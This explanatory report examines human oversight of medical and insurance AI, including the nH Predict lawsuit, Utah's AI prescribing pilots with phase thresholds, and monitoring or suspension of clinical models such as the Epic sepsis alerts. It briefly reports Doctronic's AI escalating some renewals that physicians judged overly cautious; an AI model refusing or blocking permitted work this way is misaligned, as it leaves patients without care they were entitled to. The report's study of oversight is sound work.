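A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleges that staff had little freedom to disagree with the predictions of nH Predict, a tool built by the company's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

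In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions to proceed. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. By September 2026, the case was moving towards a decision on whether the families could represent a wider class of patients.

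The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. On those numbers, appeals reversed fewer than two denials in every 1,000, and nobody re-examined the rest. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90%.

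Official data on a related decision have the same gap. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers studied denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. Of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 17, upheld one and never reconsidered 82. If each reversal corrected a mistake, between 17% and 99% of denials were wrong, depending on how many of those 82 were.

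naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by an association of care providers, blames algorithms for the high reversal rate. The data do not establish that, because they cover admission to a facility, whereas nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, and insurers also reversed most of the appealed denials that did not come from naviHealth.

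### Drafted messages and dictated notes

Review looks better in records from clinics. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford whose software offered AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. Clinicians were free to write their own replies instead, and on average they used the draft 20% of the time. The time they spent on replies did not change significantly, although they reported less burden.

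In a similar pilot at the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that physicians spent about 22% longer reading messages when they had AI drafts, and their replies were about 18% longer (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*). The physicians apparently read the drafts before sending them, but they may have spent the extra time reading the draft rather than checking it against the patient's chart.

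Neither figure measures the share of errors that clinicians caught. Clinicians may discard an accurate draft because it is too long or too formal, and they may edit a wrong one without fixing the error, as physicians did in the planted-error study of messages described earlier. Both pilots used early language models. Clinicians may now accept a larger share of drafts because the drafts are better, because clinicians check them less, or both.

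Research on speech recognition, an older technology, provides a rare count of errors in clinical notes before and after review. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 dictated notes with the original recordings. The software's raw text had 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and to 0.3 in the notes physicians signed. About four in ten signed notes still contained at least one error, though many of these were minor.

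Here human review removed about 95% of the errors, and the transcriptionists made nearly all of those corrections. They had the recording to check against, and checking was their job. The physicians started with much cleaner text, so their small improvement does not mean they were worse at finding errors.

When an AI system writes a visit note from the conversation between doctor and patient, there is usually no transcriptionist, so the physician is the first and only reviewer and often works from memory. The errors may also be harder to see. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that look odd in their sentences, while a language model can omit a symptom or add a plausible one in fluent prose. The 95% therefore reflects review with a recording, a trained checker and enough time, and a physician signing an AI-written note may have none of these.

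### Medication alerts, which clinicians mostly dismiss

For decades, prescribing software has warned clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and doses. The clinician makes a decision and the software then displays an alert, so an override means the clinician rejected the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of published studies by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

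Clinicians who dismiss most alerts but let errors in AI drafts through are doing what takes the least effort in both cases. Dismissing an alert lets the prescription go ahead, and accepting a draft gets the message sent. If effort explains much of this behaviour, the default option at an approval gate matters a great deal, and training clinicians to be more sceptical of software could make them dismiss useful alerts too.

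Many overrides are correct. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' charts and judged about half appropriate. The share varied from 12% for alerts about patients' kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts. Clinicians overrode 77% of the allergy alerts, so a hospital that looked only at its override rate might have worried about them, even though nearly all of those overrides were appropriate.

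### How to read an agreement rate

The same problem arises when clinicians agree with an AI system. Suppose two clinics each issue 1,000 AI-drafted prescriptions, and physicians in both accept 98% of them unchanged.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts that physicians correct | 18 | 11 |
| Correct drafts that physicians spoil | 2 | 9 |
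| Drafts accepted unchanged | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 2 | 89 |

Two clinics can have the same agreement rate even if Clinic A has a good AI system and careful physicians who catch 90% of its errors, while Clinic B has a poor system and physicians who catch 11%. The agreement rate depends on the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the rate of false overrides, so it isn't enough to determine any one of them. Real logs are even harder to interpret because many edits change only the wording.

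Clinic B could find its problem by having another physician check a random sample of accepted drafts against the charts. The physician should reach a decision before seeing the AI's draft. In 100 accepted drafts, the physician can expect to find about nine errors, while at Clinic A the most likely number is zero. The physician could count false overrides by checking changed drafts in a similar way.

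A short review time can show that nobody read a note, since 300 words take more than a minute to read at an ordinary pace, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted. A log of whether the reviewer opened the chart is more informative when the likely errors are omissions. Hospitals can also check how many drafts physicians accepted during a known fault. If a software update made the drafts worse for a week and physicians accepted as many as before, they were probably not checking them closely.

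Agreement rates are even less useful when an organisation rewards agreement. If staff risk discipline for departing from a prediction, as the nH Predict documents reportedly indicate, a high rate may only show that they followed instructions.

### Is human oversight only symbolic?

In a June 2026 Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection (summary reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?*, Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They give three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, a single reviewer tends to miss harms to particular groups of patients, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the output. They add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, oversight that requires a person to be always available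 is unrealistic and may even add risk.

ProPublica's description of PxDx closely fits the argument about constraints. Arithmetic also supports the point about groups of patients, because if an AI system misses a disease slightly more often in one group, no single case looks unusual and only a comparison across many cases will reveal the difference. Reviewers at approval gates see cases one at a time, and the claims that reached Cigna's medical directors reportedly did not include patients' race or gender.

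But in some of these records, review was more than symbolic. Transcriptionists removed most of the errors from dictated notes, and physicians in Google's AMIE study corrected details that the AI had invented. Even in insurance, the companies' own reviewers reversed 95% of appealed nursing-facility denials. Unlike someone signing a batch of denials, a reviewer handling an appeal has a specific objection to consider and often new records.

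Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that offers a more useful way to tell these cases apart. The commentary names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Cigna's medical directors had the authority to refuse a denial but, according to ProPublica, no time to find a reason to do so. The staff using nH Predict allegedly lacked the authority to challenge its outputs. Transcriptionists had the time and could correct the text directly.

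Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Community authority to suspend systems would create a manual circuit breaker, which could respond to patterns that no single reviewer sees. Moving liability fits the insurance cases best, because an insurer decides how many reviewers to hire and how many cases each must clear. At five minutes per claim, a medical director would have needed about 10,000 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, to review the 121,000 claims denied in two months.

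## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

In Utah's AI prescribing pilots, the amount of human review depends partly on how often physicians agree with the AI. Each company starts with an approval gate on every prescription. If the physicians agree with the AI often enough, they review prescriptions after they go out, and later they check only a sample.

Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession have been able to jointly relax specific rules for one company, initially for up to 12 months. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI use this arrangement to renew existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health uses it to diagnose acne and prescribe new treatment. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it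 does not plan to intervene.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the signed text as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which sets out each step.

The patient first verifies their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.

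The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician. The system must also escalate a case when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not define. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, which gives them a reason to check it more carefully.

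The list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances and injectables. It includes propranolol, the drug in the example of the man with migraines. Suppose he already takes propranolol and has developed asthma since his doctor prescribed it. Doctronic's questions about recent illness might reveal this, and a newly dispensed inhaler might provide a clue. But if a hospital letter is the only record of the asthma and he does not mention it, neither the AI nor a physician reading the AI's notes can know about it.

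Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what complaints it received. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement contains no automatic circuit breaker.

### What the number 250 refers to

Under the signed agreement, physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. They review every decision retrospectively for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month.

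Press accounts differ. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class on its own. The state has since adopted a similar threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

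Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic would check only 10% of cases in phase two. That contradicts the agreement, which requires review of every decision in phase two and allows sampling only in phase three. In April 2026, the state described the phases in the same order as the agreement.

Counting by group is an improvement because, with a single total, the AI could have advanced after hundreds of blood-pressure renewals and only a handful for blood thinners. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, full release would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. But a group's total can still obscure differences between its drugs. The class that contains the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban also contains aspirin, which could make up many of its 250 prescriptions.

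The signed agreement lists the measures for each phase, including the physicians' agreement rate, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. The state could therefore approve a move to the next phase with a physicians' agreement rate of 99% or 85% without breaching the terms of the signed agreement.

### The first five months

In May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. When the AI recommended renewal, at least one physician found it appropriate 97% of the time.

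The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. According to a summary reposted by Human Progress, these patients received a telehealth appointment. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | about 43 |
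| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the available information | about 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician found this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the agreement rate depends heavily on that number. If the AI recommended 200 renewals, for example, an observed agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%.

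The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the pilot advances. As in the example of the two clinics, their agreement with the AI could mean that the system is good or that the reviewers were inattentive. The state has begun an independent review.

The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favour. The second physician saw only cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If a second physician had reviewed every recommendation and, like the first, agreed with 91%, and at least one of them had agreed in 97% of cases, both would have agreed in 85% (91 + 91 − 97).

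On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases, close to their 91% agreement with the AI. This fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging if the physicians' judgements are good. But they worked from the information the AI had gathered, so both physicians and the AI could agree on a renewal that was unsafe because of a diagnosis missing from that information.

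Doctronic's application had cited a much higher figure, from a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether to continue an old drug, and the study may have defined a match more loosely. The gap between the two figures is a reason to test an AI on the task it will perform.

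Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. This would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment, but it would also change the system after physicians had reviewed it, and in the borderline cases where a mistaken approval is most likely. The earlier agreement rate would not cover those new approvals, so the state would have good reason to restart the count after a substantial change.

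### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May.

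The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and they objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and assess future proposals.

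The officials' main reason for refusing, that a physician approves every renewal, applies only to phase one, because in a later phase nobody approves renewals in advance. A high rate of agreement between the AI and the reviewer would not fully address the board's concern about outdated treatment, because both decide whether to renew a drug and can agree to renew it when a different drug would be better. The pilot agreement does require a visit with a clinician after a limited number of refills, but does not specify the number.

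The state also considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dispensing records can lack laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital letters. The memo still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and that it record why any decline.

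The best argument for Utah's pilots is that, without them, patients often wouldn't have a careful physician reviewing their prescriptions against a complete record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. In ordinary practice, a covering clinician may approve refills with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills from their own records. Strictly requiring physician review could leave some patients without their medicine.

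But the memo acknowledges that records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. It justifies the softer rule partly by citing physician review in phase one, which is temporary. It also says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing certain blood thinners. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

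In response to the dispute, the state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, from Doctronic's list. It also moved to strike a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The licensing board set up a working group that now reviews proposals with the AI office, and new proposals will also go to outside evaluators.

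About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside adversarial test found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. Even if all 250 patients in the original first phase had avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

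*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on to the state's wider experiment by October 2026. Doctronic's original term ended that month. According to the office's FAQ, the term does not renew automatically, and the office decides whether to continue it. The FAQ does not announce a continuation.

### What a release threshold can prove

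In Nolla's pilot, the AI may prescribe only low-risk topical acne treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Hard stops exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drugs. The pilot also has a numerical rule for relaxing the human approval requirement.

At first, two independent physicians must approve every Nolla prescription. According to the office's FAQ, a pilot can apply to move to weekly review after the fact once physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". The FAQ does not give an exact number of cases, so the table shows what could be concluded from several possible results.

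| Result | What could still be true |
|---|---|
| Physicians agree in 95 of 100 cases | True agreement is about 89% |
| Physicians agree in 285 of 300 cases | True agreement is about 92% |
| No misses in 10 patients who should trigger a hard stop | The AI misses about 26% of such patients |
| No misses in 30 such patients | The AI misses about 10% |
| No misses in 100 such patients | The AI misses about 3% |

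The first two rows give the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals. The others give the miss rate at which the AI would have a 5% chance of catching every patient. For example, an AI that misses 26% of hard stops has a 74% chance of catching each one, so its chance of catching all ten is 0.74^10, or about 5%.

How well a pilot tests the hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one, not how many used the service. If 3% of acne patients have a contraindication, 300 patients will include only about nine who do. Stopping all nine would be weak evidence that a rule meant to protect pregnant women is reliable.

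Simulated patients could solve much of this problem. If Nolla's system stopped all 300 varied test cases with contraindications, its miss rate on cases of that kind would probably be below 1%. The state plans for outside organisations to stress-test the pilots' safeguards. Such tests would not cover a patient who doesn't mention her pregnancy when the AI asks. Physicians who review only her answers would not notice either, so the log would not show a missed hard stop.

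The 95% threshold is also unreliable with a small sample. With 100 cases, an AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time, while one at exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time. If a company could keep adding cases until its running rate reached 95%, a weaker system would have more chances to pass.

Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, and it must escalate any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Its thresholds are stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. With that many disagreements, the true agreement rates could still be about 96% and 98.3%.

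Doctronic's 91% would fail both Nolla's threshold and Legion's first one. Its 97%, which counts a favourable second opinion, would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. A threshold therefore means little unless the agreement specifies how to count cases where the physicians disagree with each other.

A very high threshold can also reward a company whose reviewers defer to the AI. If two physicians agree in only about 90% of cases, an AI can match them in 98% only if its cases are easier or the reviewers lean towards its recommendations. Renewing a stable patient's antidepressant may well be easier, but a company that employs its own reviewers and needs 98% agreement to advance has little reason to discourage them from deferring to the AI.

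The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for a better comparison in companies' public reports, between the rate of disagreement between the AI and physicians and a measured rate of disagreement among physicians. It also calls for the reports to give the dates on which a pilot changed phase and the results that justified the change. However, its list of minimum contents omits the number of cases reviewed, which readers need to calculate the uncertainty in these rates.

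### After the gate opens

In a pilot's last phase, physicians review only a sample of renewals, so they find few individual errors. Suppose Doctronic's AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are unsafe. If physicians review 5% of the renewals, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. If they review 10%, the chance is still about 35%. These figures assume that physicians would recognise every unsafe renewal they saw, which the experiments described earlier make doubtful.

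Reviewing prescriptions after the fact is less risky for renewals than for new prescriptions, because the patient has taken the drug before and a physician may be able to correct a mistake within days. But this depends on how soon the review happens, since a monthly sample could find the mistake after the patient has finished a 30-day supply.

A physician's name stays on every prescription even when no physician has read it. Under Doctronic's signed agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. This protection is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's claim that licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients can still sue, which preserves some accountability, but the physician's name on a prescription is not evidence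 of an approval gate.

Nolla's pilot has something closer to a circuit breaker. The company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. Autonomous prescribing then pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, this rule specifies both the trigger and the fallback.

The trigger still depends on someone connecting the harm to the prescription. A patient who has a severe reaction may go to an emergency department that does not know an AI prescribed the drug, and the company may never hear about it. The fallback also needs physicians who are available to review prescriptions. At 10,000 prescriptions a month, spending three minutes on each would take 500 physician-hours, or 1,000 if two physicians had to approve each one. A company that had cut its reviewing staff after leaving the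 first phase would have to find those hours immediately or stop prescribing.

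## Studies of monitoring and automatic suspension of clinical models

The pause rule in Nolla's Utah agreement takes effect only after someone reports a serious harm. A hospital can instead monitor a model continuously and step in earlier, if it measures something that changes when the model fails. It can measure the model's inputs and outputs, how clinicians respond to them, and patient outcomes.

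### What each measurement can reveal

Take a model that alerts nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Measurement | A fault it can reveal | How soon | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A software link stops sending laboratory results | Minutes to weeks | The same results now mean something different for patients |
| Outputs | Twice as many patients trigger an alert | Hours to weeks | The usual number of alerts, but for the wrong patients |
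| Overrides | Nurses start dismissing most alerts | Days to weeks | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Outcomes | Few of the patients with alerts turn out to have sepsis | Days to months | Anything that treatment hides |

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on medical images, including chest X-rays from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that a model's measured performance is a poor guide to whether its input data have changed. A hospital would want to investigate a change in inputs that has not yet reduced accuracy, but a circuit breaker that shut the model down because of it would have tripped falsely.

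Overrides are hard to interpret, as the insurance and prescribing records showed. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends breaking them down by ward, role and seniority, because a specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may reflect different problems. If alerts keep rising without a matching rise in clinical action, the paper also recommends reviewing whether to keep the tool.

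Outcomes can take months to arrive, as with a model described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* that predicts death within six months. The choice of statistic matters too. A common one is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a hospital readmission model whose AUC passed the usual standard even though most of its high-risk flags were wrong. A breaker set on the AUC would have left that model running.

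### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

The best-documented suspension of a clinical model took place at the University of Michigan in April 2020. The hospital was using the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic, to estimate each patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported far more alerts than they could handle. The hospital's clinical AI governing committee then took the model out of use. The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the suspension, and its authors include the committee's chair, Karandeep Singh.

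The nurses' report of a surge can be checked against *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which counted the alerts that the model's scores would have generated at Michigan and three other health systems, allowing one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 patient | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
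|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The surge in alerts was real, and these figures allow a rough comparison between the committee and an automatic breaker. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 patient, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. If Michigan followed the average, a breaker set at 14% would have tripped in the second week after that patient, about a week before the committee acted. A breaker set at 1,200 alerts a day across the 24 hospitals would have tripped in the third week, about when Michigan's nurses were complaining. An automatic breaker would therefore have acted at most a week earlier than the committee, and only if it tracked the share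 of patients with an alert rather than the number of alerts.

It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and attribute them to COVID-19 changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. A circuit breaker based on alert volume would respond the same way to a faulty model as to a ward full of very sick patients. A committee can at least ask which is causing the alerts, and whether nurses have time to respond to them either way.

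The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. In nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, it generated alerts for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A circuit breaker that compares a model's performance only with its past performance would not detect that the model had performed poorly from the start.

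Neither the letter nor the study describes a fallback for the paused alerts or reports whether clinicians took longer to recognise sepsis without them. The pause may have been temporary. When the study came out in late 2021, Singh described the hospital's alert threshold in the present tense in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic later overhauled the model and changed its definition of sepsis. The case shows that a hospital could stop a model within weeks, but not whether stopping it helped patients.

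Michigan's nurses noticed the problem because it interrupted their work. At Penn Medicine, an algorithm that identified patients at high risk of dying failed less visibly. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that during the pandemic the algorithm became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die, and that a routine technical check uncovered the decline. The researcher who led a 2022 study of the tool said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy.

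Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that hospitals have traditionally relied on clinicians, patients and families to notice safety problems. They see nothing to report when a model fails to send an alert, so automatic monitoring adds more in that case than when a model sends a ward too many alerts.

### When successful treatment makes a model look wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 40 would develop dangerously low blood pressure without early treatment. Nurses respond to the alerts by giving fluids, which prevents 20 of the 40 episodes. The hospital then records the predicted event in only 20 of the 100 flagged patients, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%, although it has not changed.

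*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, which uses a similar example, calls such a model a victim of its own success. A breaker set to trip when fewer than 30% of alerts proved right would shut down a model that was protecting 20 patients in every 100 it flagged. If the model then kept running with its alerts hidden from staff, patients would go untreated for longer and its predictions would come true again. The hospital might conclude that the fault had cleared, switch the alerts back on and see the same apparent decline.

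Retraining a model on records of patients whose care its predictions changed could make it worse, because it would learn that patients with warning signs seldom deteriorate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of monitoring studies by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, describes research by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback avoided harmful retraining. One model can also distort the records used to judge or train another. Akhil Vaid, who has studied this effect, calls the result a "model-eat-model world" in IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* and recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected.

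Clinicians' actions can also make a model look better than it is. If a doctor already suspects sepsis and orders tests or antibiotics, those orders enter the record, and the model may raise its score because of them. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the Epic model had an AUC of 0.87 in an evaluation of 77,000 adults when predictions from every stage of the hospital stay were included. The earlier Michigan study excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened and found an AUC of 0.63. The two studies differed in other ways, but a hospital that monitored an AUC based on all predictions could keep a model that mostly repeated what its doctors already knew.

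The most reliable remedy is to compare similar patients with and without the alerts. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomisation where feasible. A hospital could, for example, withhold a random 5% of alerts and count how many of those patients developed the predicted event. This would measure accuracy fairly but deny some patients a warning that might have helped them. Where that is unacceptable, a circuit breaker triggered by missing data or software errors is safer than one triggered by outcomes, because treatment distorts measurements of missing data and software errors less.

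### Detecting change without waiting for outcomes

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hospital can detect harmful changes in its data before it knows what happened to patients. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They trained a model to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then replayed later records as though the model were in use.

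The detector runs recent patients' data through a model trained on earlier patients and collects the predicted probabilities. A statistical test then checks whether these predictions and those for the earlier patients could plausibly come from the same population. The detector does not require outcome data. To follow changes over time, the researchers applied it to a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

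The monitoring system detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and between patients who came from nursing homes and those who did not. At one hospital, it also detected changes in the number of orders for BNP and D-dimer tests, which help diagnose heart failure and blood clots. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 after these changes. The system detected no shift when a hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a kind of change that Finlayson and colleagues list as a possible cause of problems. A hospital that guesses which changes matter could therefore monitor the wrong ones.

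Averaging over months can also hide a fault that lasts only weeks. The detector found no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single block, but it found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave, when they used the moving window.

When the detector found a shift, the simulated system retrained the model instead of suspending it. Subasri and colleagues report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to accept. The AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main groups of diagnoses. The researchers also seem to have tuned the retraining schedule on the same period in which they measured the gain, which tends to inflate results. The evidence that the detector detects shifts is stronger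 than the evidence for the size of this benefit.

### Five models that check another model's brain scans

Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model judges each case separately, whereas a drift detector looks for changes across many patients. It works on commercial products whose internal workings the hospital cannot see. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to look for bleeding on head CT scans, the same task as the commercial AI being monitored. When the five disagree with the commercial AI, the system tells the radiologist to have less confidence in the commercial AI's result.

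The researchers tested this on 2,919 scans, using an AI that the FDA had cleared.

| | Commercial AI right | Commercial AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

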